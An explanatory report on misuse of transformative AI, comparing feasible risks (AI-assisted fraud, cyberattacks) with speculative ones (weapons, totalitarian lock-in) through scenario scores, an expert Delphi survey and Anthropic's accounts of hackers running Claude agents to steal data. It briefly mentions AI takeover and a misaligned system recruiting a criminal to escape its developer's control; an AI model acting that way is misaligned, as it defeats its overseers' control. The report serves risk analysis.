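# Misuse of Transformative AI: Near-Term Feasible Risks and Speculative, More Catastrophic Ones

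## What do misuse, feasible and speculative mean here?

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is harm that results from how people choose to use AI systems. Criminals already use AI to write scams and to help them break into computer networks. Other forms of misuse are only forecasts, such as a terrorist group building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, or a dictatorship using AI surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow. These dangers differ greatly in how strong the evidence for them is and in how much damage they would do, and people who argue about which to work on often confuse the two.

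Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, while choosing priorities for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Roughly, it is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky's more detailed definition gives AI three ways to qualify. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a change. It could do the tasks behind most of the world's jobs or wages, as of 2016, for about what a human worker costs. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the change, as surveillance systems or autonomous weapons might. Because the definition depends on AI's effect on the world, a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. The category is therefore wider than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a machine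 able to do any intellectual task a person can.

Three years later, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. A chatbot that changed office work everywhere would count as transformative only if the change rivalled industrialisation. But people can do serious harm with AI that falls well short of that standard, and much of the evidence about what stronger systems might allow comes from tests on today's systems.

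### Misuse, accident and takeover

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, groups AI risks by what goes wrong. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The extreme case is AI takeover, where a system seizes control from people. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing it, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one party's conduct would not have prevented the harm.

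This definition of misuse suits a company deciding whom to bar from its product, but it fits governments badly. If a state builds its own AI and uses it to crush the opposition, that would not count as misuse, because the state is the developer and approves of the use. The definition also leaves out recklessness. This report therefore uses "misuse" more broadly, to mean intentional or reckless harm that results from people's choices about how to use AI, as long as the AI is not defying its operators.

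Reckless deployment is hard to classify as either misuse or accident. Suppose a government, fearing that a rival will strike first, connects an AI system to its missile-warning network over the objections of engineers who have not finished testing it. The system reports a nonexistent attack, and commanders retaliate. Nobody wanted a war, and the AI did its assigned job badly. In the DeepMind scheme, this is a mistake with a structural cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had already argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that AI's destabilising effect on nuclear deterrence does not fit neatly into either misuse or accident. In a LessWrong forum debate, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligent but unintended disasters between the two. Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

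Under the broader definition, the missile case counts as misuse because officials knowingly took the risk. If they had tested the system carefully and it had still failed, it would be an accident. If the system had invented the attack to serve a goal of its own, it would be misalignment. Real events may mix these categories. For example, Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it escape its developer's control.

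Solving misalignment would not solve misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that general AI which faithfully pursues human goals still carries a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment methods plausibly increase it. An obedient AI is useful to anyone who gives it orders, including people who intend harm. They also think some approaches to alignment could, in principle, reduce misalignment without increasing the risk of misuse.

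### What makes a pathway feasible

A pathway is a chain of events from someone's use of AI to a particular harm. It is feasible if a realistic actor could complete it with AI that exists or that developers are likely to build within a few years. Feasibility depends on what the model can do, who can access it, what those people could do without it, and what physical or organisational work would remain even with its help.

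A little arithmetic shows why the model's ability is not enough. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat many attacks as a series of phases that must all succeed. The chance of overall success is then a product:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance that a phase succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. In an invented example, a plot needs expertise (a 20% chance of getting it), materials (10%) and a group that holds together undetected (50%), so its chance of success is 1%. If AI raises the expertise figure to 80%, the total rises to 4%, a serious fourfold increase. But even guaranteed expertise would raise it only to 5%, because the plotters would still have to get the materials. A crime that takes place entirely in software has fewer phases that depend on something the model doesn't supply.

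The same model ignores the correlation between phases. An actor who is good at one phase is often good at the next, so a state laboratory and a lone beginner have very different chances of completing them all, and an average over both describes neither. For biological and chemical weapons, nobody has a firm figure for the later phases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the remaining material barriers as difficult to assess. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, suggest that information might not be a major barrier to a biological attack.

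Access varies with how a developer releases a model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside the developer's control. The developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier on harm, which they set at 1 for a model the public reaches through a company's servers, below 1 where the company restricts access, and possibly above 1 for open weights. The ordering is sensible, but the values are their own illustrative guesses, and they consider their evidence weakest on release conditions.

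### Uplift, and compared with what

Uplift is how much better or faster someone does a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. In the terms that Anterola and colleagues use, the harm AI adds along a pathway is

(N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that one succeeds and h the harm from each success. The first bracket describes the world with AI and the second the world without it. (Each bracket is an expected harm, the size of the damage weighted by its probability.) AI can add harm without making any single attacker more skilful, simply because more people try.

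*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the different ways organisations define "uplift". Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK government's AI safety institute focuses on bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the term for one model's improvement over an earlier one, which does not involve human performance. Two "uplift" results may therefore not be comparable.

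Many alarming demonstrations fall short on the second bracket. In 2023, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest potential pandemic pathogens, and the exercise attracted attention from policymakers. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) points out that the exercise did not test whether a search engine would have served the students as well, and that follow-up studies that did make this comparison had more mixed results. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse of open models against a six-step list that includes existing risk, existing defences and evidence of added risk. Six were incomplete, which does not make them wrong, but they could not show on their own that open models had added to the danger.

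So the usual comparison is with what people can do using the internet alone. In the eight-week laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), one group of beginners had language models and the internet. The other had only the internet, with firewalls blocking every known AI tool, including the AI summaries on search pages. Such precautions are now necessary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) is a reporting standard for benchmark tests, which score a model's own answers, but it also gives some provisional advice on trials with human participants. It warns that search engines increasingly have AI built in and that participants can consult a chatbot at home after hours.

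If people in the control group secretly use AI, the measured gap shrinks and the trial understates what AI contributes. Researchers also have to choose a baseline. A comparison with an internet free of AI measures the effect of AI as a whole. A company deciding whether to release one more model may instead want to compare it with what people can already do using the models on the market, and by that measure the same model could add very little.

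### Three kinds of evidence

Goldstein and Sastry sort evidence of malicious use into plausibility, performance and observed use; the initials give their framework its name.

Plausibility is whether a system can do the harmful thing at all, even once. Developers usually test this by red-teaming, in which testers play the adversary and try to get the harmful result. They can do this before release, so nobody has to be hurt first. A success shows only that the harm is possible, since a system that manages something once in a hundred tries may be useless to a criminal. A failure is also weak evidence, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem, and more testing reduces it but doesn't remove it.

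Performance is how well and how reliably the system does the task, and at what cost, compared with the alternatives. Uplift trials, written benchmarks and field experiments all measure it. In one experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often. This is good evidence that someone could fake public opinion this way, but it doesn't show that anyone has. Performance tests also tend to leave out the defences an attacker would meet, and the most informative tests would be unethical, such as giving a new system to a real propaganda agency to see what happens.

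Observed use is what people are known to do, based on company monitoring, journalism and incident databases. Studying it doesn't require guessing people's intentions, which experts do badly. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police. But misusers try to avoid detection. If those who escape notice differ from those who get caught, as seems likely, the known cases are misleading, and collecting more of them may make the bias worse. Today's use also doesn't show what the same people will do with a better model.

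Misuse risks can be ranked by how directly the evidence bears on their likelihood, with observed use at the top. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives evidence that AI is already used in fraud and cyberattacks, so these rank highest. Help with biological weapons ranks lower because the evidence comes from tests. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help beginners develop such weapons. Weapons that nobody has invented and dictatorships that nobody could end hardly fit in this ranking because nobody can test them. The case for worrying about them rests on theory and scenarios.

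A danger that sits low on the scale may still be real. If a disaster could happen only once, observed use would come too late to help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but waiting may leave people exposed.

### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Severity is how much harm a pathway does if completed. The word "catastrophic" covers a very wide range of severity. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. Shah and colleagues reserve "severe harm" for incidents that significantly harm humanity. A bombing could meet the first standard and fall far short of the second, so any claim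 about catastrophe needs a stated threshold.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. According to *Existential catastrophe*, a topic page of the Effective Altruism Forum, the collapse of civilisation would qualify only if it were global and irreversible; a global collapse from which people recovered would be a global catastrophe. A war that killed a billion people might therefore not qualify, while a permanent worldwide tyranny could, even with far fewer deaths. Philosophers still disagree about the exact definition. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether it should depend on lost potential or lost expected value, and whose probabilities should count.

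### Two axes

A pathway is speculative if it depends on capabilities, actors or social changes for which there is little direct evidence. That is a separate matter from its size, and all four combinations occur:

| | Smaller harm | Larger harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasible** | A swindler uses AI-written messages to empty a pensioner's bank account | State-backed hackers use AI in an attack that costs businesses over $1 billion |
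| **Speculative** | A burglar sends a household robot to break into homes | A small group uses AI to impose a world dictatorship that no later generation can end |

New evidence could raise or lower any of these. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* likewise scores likelihood and severity separately.

The common labels "near-term" and "long-term" obscure the difference between feasible and speculative risks. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers use them for four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, and how certain and how extreme those effects are. This confusion has led people to respond to claims their opponents didn't make. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect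 such AI soon, although Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon.

A "speculative" pathway could still open soon. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, and a pathway that depends on such a system could be only that far off even if there is almost no direct evidence for it.

Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that the dimensions are related, since anyone looking for the largest effects may have to consider less certain ones. Part of the apparent link probably comes from what people choose to study. Hardly anyone has a reason to write papers about dangers that are both speculative and small, so the speculative dangers in the literature are the enormous ones. This makes speculativeness and size look more closely related than they are.

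## How have researchers ranked misuse risks by likelihood and severity?

Methods for judging the risk of malicious use are fragmented, as Goldstein and Sastry complain, and two attempts to rank misuse risks used very different ones. Samuel Martin wrote thirteen short stories in which people use AI to ruin the future, and scored each for plausibility and severity. A team led from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts for probabilities. Both rankings put weapons and cyberattacks at or near the top, but they agree less on which risks come next. Neither method produces numbers good enough for calculating expected harm.

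### Martin's report and the survey behind it

Martin's report came out on 6 November 2024. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation mainly concerned with preventing suffering on an enormous scale, summarised it a month later in *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024). Much of the news Martin's report cites is from 2023, so its picture of what AI could soon do is older than its date suggests.

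The rankings started with a survey by Clarke, apc and Schuett (2021), *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, about which route to an existential catastrophe from AI was most likely. They sent it to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations in August 2020 and got 75 replies. (Martin's report misdates the survey to 2019.) Respondents divided their probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. Three of the five scenarios involved humans losing control of AI, and the remaining two were AI-driven war and destructive misuse. Respondents had to assume that a catastrophe had happened and judge what had caused it, so their answers don't show how likely any of these disasters is.

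According to Martin, the median respondent gave 20% to "other". Going by the medians, war, misuse and "other" together got about 40%, so "other", which had no description, got roughly half of the probability outside AI takeover. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 out of 7. In the discussion below *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Schuett acknowledged that the scenarios were not cleanly exclusive, which makes it harder to interpret the probabilities respondents gave them.

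Martin used the survey's written "other" answers to build a fuller list of scenarios. The scores are Martin's own and, according to the report, come from "initial intuition and judgement".

### Thirteen scenarios

Martin sorts disasters by how they end. In *war*, states destroy themselves with the help of AI-enabled weapons. *Decay* covers the use of such weapons outside war, for instance by terrorists, and the adoption of other AI that leaves civilisation dangerously fragile. *Totalitarianism* is a permanent social order that is obviously horrible. A *non-anthropocentric disaster* is a permanent order that looks acceptable but loses most of the future's potential, perhaps because animals continue to suffer or people create conscious AI systems that suffer. This last category has question marks instead of scores because its severity depends on philosophical assumptions and some of its scenarios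 are almost impossible to predict.

The other three categories contain thirteen scenarios, each scored from 1 to 10 for plausibility and for severity. Plausibility is relative to the other scenarios. Severity is meant to be the chance that the scenario, if it happens, leads to existential catastrophe, with 10 meaning certainty.

| Category | Scenario | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
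| Decay | Misaligned Metrics | Companies rush out unreliable AI, and people rely on it everywhere | 7 | 2 |
| Decay | Monolithic Monopoly | One AI company becomes too powerful to regulate | 6 | 3 |
| Decay | Cascading Collapse | A cyberattack brings down a heavily automated world economy | 4 | 4 |
| Decay | Heaven on Earth | Addictive AI entertainment hollows out society | 3 | 4 |
| Decay | Hell on Earth | AI propaganda spreads ideologies that glorify suffering | 2 | 8 |
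| Decay | 21st Century Visigoths | Small groups everywhere acquire weapons of mass destruction | 5 | 8 |
| Totalitarianism | 2084 | China gains a huge lead in AI and conquers the world | 2 | 6 |
| Totalitarianism | Silent Strings | A coalition spreads a totalitarian ideology through trade and propaganda | 3 | 5 |
| Totalitarianism | Freedom in Security | Democracies adopt surveillance against terrorism and never give it up | 3 | 4 |
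| Totalitarianism | Let Them Eat Cake | Automation leaves most people without work or political power | 6 | 4 |
| Totalitarianism | Authoritarian Pivotal Act | A company uses an obedient superintelligent AI to take over the world | 3 | 4 |
| War | The 60 Second War | The United States and China fight with weapons worse than nuclear ones | 4 | 9 |
| War | Catalytic Conflict | A false alarm from an AI system starts a nuclear war between NATO and Russia | 5 | 7 |

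The plausibility scores are for a future ten to twenty years away in which AI has advanced gradually and mostly does what its operators want. They don't account for the chance that the future turns out differently. For comparison, Martin would give one kind of takeover by misaligned AI a plausibility of about 4.

Martin concludes that war is the biggest threat. Great wars have happened before. It is easy to see how one might escalate to nuclear weapons, and fairly clear how particular AI systems might make things worse, for example by weakening nuclear deterrence or helping a state hide a weapons programme. Totalitarian states, by contrast, have been rare, and a peaceful global takeover would need extraordinarily effective persuasion, for which the report found no good evidence. Decay looks plausible because much of it continues existing trends, but most of its harms are diffuse and do not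 obviously lead to existential catastrophe. Martin also warns that a scenario that continues current trends can still be less than 50% likely, because people may react.

Another argument for concentrating on war is that it is easier to study. Researchers can test whether an AI system could help build a given weapon, but it is much harder to find out whether persuasion tools would favour totalitarian ideologies in a society quite unlike today's. This is a decent reason to start with war, but it is not evidence of how dangerous war is. A ranking that mixes danger with ease of study will tend to favour the most easily studied risks.

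War's first place also depends on how the categories are drawn. 21st Century Visigoths scores 5 and 8, at least as high as Catalytic Conflict on both, and falls under decay only because terrorists rather than armies use the weapons. Martin accepts that it may be as threatening as the war scenarios and has much in common with them. A category covering mass-casualty weapons, whoever uses them, would more naturally have ranked first.

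### Which weapons come first

To look at war more closely, Martin compared eight technologies that AI might advance, asking nine questions about each. The questions about feasibility are whether AI could soon do the intellectual work, whether a specialised system would be enough, how much depends on physical hardware, whether machines could make that hardware too, and whether treaties or public opposition would prevent development. The questions about danger are whether countermeasures exist, whether the technology could start or escalate a war, and whether using it could do more damage than a nuclear war. The answers range from "clearly yes" to "clearly no".

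Biological weapons and cyberattacks rank as near-term risks, meaning within about five years. Both depend heavily on software, and the necessary hardware already exists, although limited access to specialised equipment still holds back biological weapons. Autonomous drones, automated strategic command and faster weapons research rank as intermediate risks because armed forces have to develop, test and buy these technologies, which they tend to do slowly. Advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons (engineered at the scale of molecules) and orbital weapons are long-term risks, ten to thirty years off, because they would probably require new science and the automation of complicated manufacturing.

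This ranking is mainly by how soon each risk could arrive, and a ranking by destructiveness would look quite different. Martin thinks nanoweapons and orbital weapons could plausibly be far worse than nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks rank near the top because they need so little besides software, but Martin thinks they probably could not do as much damage as a nuclear war unless the world were very heavily automated. Only biological weapons look both near-term and potentially worse than nuclear war.

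The report's choice of the worst technologies changes accordingly. Its summary singles out biological weapons and cyberattacks, but Martin later picks biological weapons and automated strategic command as the two most likely to contribute to a catastrophic war, while admitting uncertainty. Automated command might not make weapons deadlier, but it could turn a misreading into a nuclear exchange within minutes. A good AI adviser could instead calm a crisis.

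Martin lists ten developments that would change the ranking. Faster progress in robotics would bring drones and automated weapons research forward. If AI helped defenders secure computer systems faster than attackers could find new weaknesses, cyberattacks would rank lower. A shortage of good biological data would push AI-designed biological weapons further into the future. The list makes the ranking more useful because later readers can check which of these developments have happened.

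### Scores that only rank

Multiplying each scenario's two scores would make the 60 Second War (4 × 9 = 36) and Catalytic Conflict (5 × 7 = 35) look about equally worrying, and Visigoths (40) more worrying than either.

Martin does not do this, and the scores don't allow it. The report describes its plausibility ratings as ordinal, which means they work like finishing places in a race. A 5 is more plausible than a 4, but nobody has said by how much. Suppose that plausibility scores of 4 and 5 stand for probabilities of 2% and 10%, and that severity scores of 7 and 9 stand for a 30% and a 60% chance of existential catastrophe. Then:

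- The 60 Second War: 2% × 60% = 1.2%
- Catalytic Conflict: 10% × 30% = 3%

Now suppose instead that the plausibility scores stand for 8% and 10%, and the severity scores for 5% and 50%:

- The 60 Second War: 8% × 50% = 4%
- Catalytic Conflict: 10% × 5% = 0.5%

Both sets of invented numbers respect the order of the scores, and they rank the two wars in opposite ways.

The severity scores seem to combine the chance of losing the whole future with the amount of death and damage along the way, so a reader who cares mainly about one can't recover it from the score. If 10 means certain existential catastrophe, an 8 should mean that one is quite likely. Yet Martin gives Visigoths an 8 while writing that it seems unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by itself. Martin gives Cascading Collapse a 4, despite calling human extinction very unlikely and expecting deaths in the millions at worst.

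The scenarios can still be partly ranked, no matter what the numbers stand for. One scenario ranks above another if it scores at least as high on both plausibility and severity, and higher on one of them. By that test, Visigoths ranks above Catalytic Conflict, and only four of the thirteen scenarios have no other ranked above them: Misaligned Metrics, Let Them Eat Cake, Visigoths and the 60 Second War. Choosing among those four would require knowing how much extra severity makes up for a given loss of plausibility, which can't be determined from the scores.

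### Long stories and many routes

Martin calls most of the war scenarios "highly conjunctive", meaning that they need many things to happen together. The report breaks the path from an AI technology to the end of civilisation into five steps. The AI becomes capable enough, someone builds and deploys the weapon, a war starts, the war escalates to total war, and the total war proves to be civilisation-ending. If each step were an independent coin toss, the chance of all five would be

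0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/32, or about 3%.

The same arithmetic reduced the chance of a successful attack in the previous section. Readers of a scenario can easily forget it, because added details make a story easier to believe even though they can never make it more probable. For example, a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in which both sides release biological weapons cannot be more likely than a war between the United States and China.

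One good reply is that the steps are not independent. An arms race that produces new weapons also makes war more likely, and a war fought with those weapons may be harder to stop. If the first step has a 50% chance and each of the four later steps has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 20%.

The other reply is that a disaster can happen in many ways. The war need not be over Taiwan or involve China. If there were ten independent routes to the same outcome, each with a chance of 1 in 32, the chance that at least one would lead there is

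1 − (1 − 1/32)¹⁰, or about 27%.

Martin seems to rely on this argument when rating war as moderately plausible overall, despite the long chains of assumptions in the individual stories. The argument is fair if the routes are separate, but they usually overlap. If all ten depend on the same two coin tosses, such as whether AI becomes capable enough and whether states build the weapons, the total falls to about 18%, and adding more routes could never raise it above 25%.

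Martin's score of 4 for the 60 Second War could refer to the exact story or to all wars fought with new superweapons. It is surely too high for the exact story. It could be reasonable for the broader category, but the report doesn't say how broad that category is. Broad categories naturally seem more plausible than narrow ones, which may also have raised the score for decay, a category that Martin admits covers a wide range of outcomes.

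### A poll of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about broad risks directly rather than through stories. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, so the answers predate the AI progress of 2026.

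The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI misalignment. The list came from an earlier project that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Experts gave probabilities only for risks they said they knew about, so each group was smaller than the total number of experts who took part. In all, 84 people claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, 80 in power centralisation and 71 in false information.

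For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm it might cause by September 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to intangibles such as democracy and privacy. The experts did this first assuming no additional measures against AI risk ("business as usual"), then assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

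These are the average chances of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

With mitigation, no risk fell below 5% and only five stayed above 10%. False information was not among those five, so its figure was between 5% and 10%.

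"Weapons and cyberattacks," the entry closest to plain misuse, covers people who use AI to write malware, develop or improve weapons, or cause mass harm with them. "Dangerous capabilities" overlaps with it but also includes harm from misaligned systems and accidents. "Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or states racing to build AI and cutting corners.

Mitigation removes a little over two-fifths of the estimated risk from weapons and cyberattacks, leaving about one chance in eight. This is weak evidence that the problem is tractable, because the mitigation scenario was deliberately vague and each expert may have imagined different policies. Saeri and colleagues also point out that a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to fall. They did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

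To reduce the dependence on specialists, all 272 experts were also asked to pick the three risks that worried them most from the whole list. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), power centralisation (23.5%), and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Agreement was limited, since almost three-quarters of the experts left out even the most common choice.

### A million deaths or a hundred billion dollars

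The definition of "catastrophic" makes the headline figures hard to use. It puts a million deaths on the same level as a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death, and as "authoritarian lock-in", a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in might belong closer to a hundred million deaths. The level also has no upper limit, so it groups human extinction with a computer failure that costs $100 billion.

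This matters most for weapons and cyberattacks. A cyberattack might well cost $100 billion without killing anyone, whereas an attack with a biological weapon might kill millions. The 21% could mostly reflect the risk of costly cyberattacks, mostly the risk of deadly weapons, or both equally. It can't be compared with forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics, which cover a much narrower risk. During pilot testing, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Risks involving cybercrime therefore start from a high level of damage when judged against the financial threshold for "catastrophe".

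The study's own ranking by average severity has the same problem as Martin's scores. It numbers the levels from 1 to 5 and averages them, which treats the step from minor to substantial harm as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic. The top five risks are almost tied, with averages between 3.44 and 3.49. Their probabilities of catastrophe differ more, and ranking by those probabilities gives a different order. False information is in the top five by average severity with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, while AI misalignment is not, although its chance was about 17%.

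Even those probabilities are averages of what people believe, as Saeri and colleagues stress, and no record of past AI catastrophes exists to check them against. Averages can also hide disagreement. If four-fifths of a panel said 5% and the rest said 85%, the mean would be 21%, which nobody on the panel believed. Something milder may have happened here, because the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, and the one for power centralisation from 12.1% to 24.8%. These intervals show how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts, not how far the experts might be from the truth. They also overlap so much that the order of the two risks is uncertain.

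These figures may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each rated the risks they specialise in. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments whose estimates for AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, though one of those used a threshold of 800 million deaths, so most of the gap between the tournaments and the survey could come from the definition. They describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, which is not very reassuring because an order of magnitude below 21% is about 2%.

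The risks also should not be combined as if they were independent. Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. Many also overlap, so a single AI-assisted attack might count under dangerous capabilities, weapons and competitive dynamics. Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and treating them as independent would put the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 at 85% or more.

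### Where the two rankings agree and part

Martin and the Delphi panel agree most strongly on weapons and cyberattacks. Martin asked what each technology would require, while the panel pooled opinions. Their agreement is some reason for confidence, but less than two independent measurements would give, because both draw on people who specialise in AI risk and have probably read many of the same arguments.

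Martin and the panel seem to disagree sharply about power, but much of the gap comes from their definitions. Martin considers a totalitarian takeover fairly implausible, while the panel gave power centralisation an 18% chance of catastrophe within five years. The panel's category includes any concentration of wealth and power among those who control AI, so a company that grew too rich to regulate would count. Martin's closest equivalents, Monolithic Monopoly and Let Them Eat Cake, both score 6 for plausibility, well above the stories of world conquest. Martin and the panel could easily agree that AI will concentrate power and disagree only about how often that ends in permanent tyranny, which the panel was not asked about separately.

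In the Delphi study, false information means falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, so much of it isn't misuse. Deliberate disinformation has its own entry. Martin treats the erosion of shared truth as a form of decay that is likely to happen but unlikely to end civilisation by itself. The Delphi panel gave false information a high average severity but a lower chance of catastrophe than the other four leading risks, which fits Martin's view reasonably well. But the panel set the bar for catastrophe at a million deaths within five years, far lower than the existential catastrophe Martin had in mind over ten or twenty.

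The panel offers almost no evidence on Martin's main conclusion, that war is the greatest danger, because none of its 24 risks is war. Someone worried about a conflict between nuclear powers would have had to register that concern under weapons and cyberattacks, which also covers malware, or under competitive dynamics, which also covers rushed product launches.

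## Could the cyberattacks and fraud that AI already assists become catastrophic?

Criminals and spies already use AI for cyberattacks and fraud, but whether either could become catastrophic depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. Hackers have stolen several billion dollars at a time, so an AI-assisted crime causing more than $1 billion in damage seems likely within a few years. A cyberattack that kills thousands of people would be much harder to carry out, and no documented case comes close.

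### What Anthropic caught

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the Claude AI models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. They cover seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means covertly using one model's answers to train a rival. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found and warns that they are not typical. They show what some people have managed to do with AI, but not how common such attacks are.

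The hackers included suspected state spies, criminals after money and political activists. One Russian-speaking group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the design details of an unannounced product. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. AI helped at every stage, including sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and people stepped in mainly to adjust the automated process.

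Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment-card records, and reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. In another case, they broke into a software supplier and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

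People still chose the victims and reviewed what the AI retrieved, but they needed fewer colleagues and less time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, single operators handled dozens of victims in parallel and finished some breaches in two to three hours. Two people whom Anthropic described as undergraduates in Hunan, China, targeted roughly fifty organisations and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Criminals committed similar crimes before AI agents existed; ShinyHunters, for example, was already stealing data on a large scale.

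The fraud cases are less dramatic. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps designed to cheat their users, and one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates ran an online shop for stolen card details. Fraud does its damage through many small losses. A scheme that took $500 from each of two million people would cost them $1 billion, although a regulator might not count it as a single incident. AI could make such a scheme easier by writing to each victim individually, but the fraudsters would still have to move the money without banks noticing.

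### The 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied a larger group of Anthropic's users, 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

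A high score doesn't mean that an attack succeeded or would have. Guru and colleagues add the three parts of the score rather than multiplying them, so a zero on one part doesn't bring the total to zero. Someone who builds working malicious software but never uses it still scores well above zero. Adding the parts makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate first, but it makes the scores a poor guide to the harm done.

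Most banned users wanted help preparing for attacks. About 69% used Claude to develop their tools, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to spread through a network they had already entered. Those 54 scored 56 on average, compared with 47 for the whole group. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, so people with modest skills could be among the more worrying cases.

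The rise from 33% to 56% may partly reflect better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. They included only accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail, and a change in which accounts meet that test could produce a rise of this size by itself. Suppose that a third of all malicious users are risky in both halves of the year. If, in the second half, the company becomes two and a half times as likely to catch and document a risky user as a low-risk one, the risky share of its sample becomes

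2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 2) = 56%

with no change in what people are doing. Guru and colleagues do have other evidence of a real shift, since requests for help inside networks also became more common. Better detection could have affected that too.

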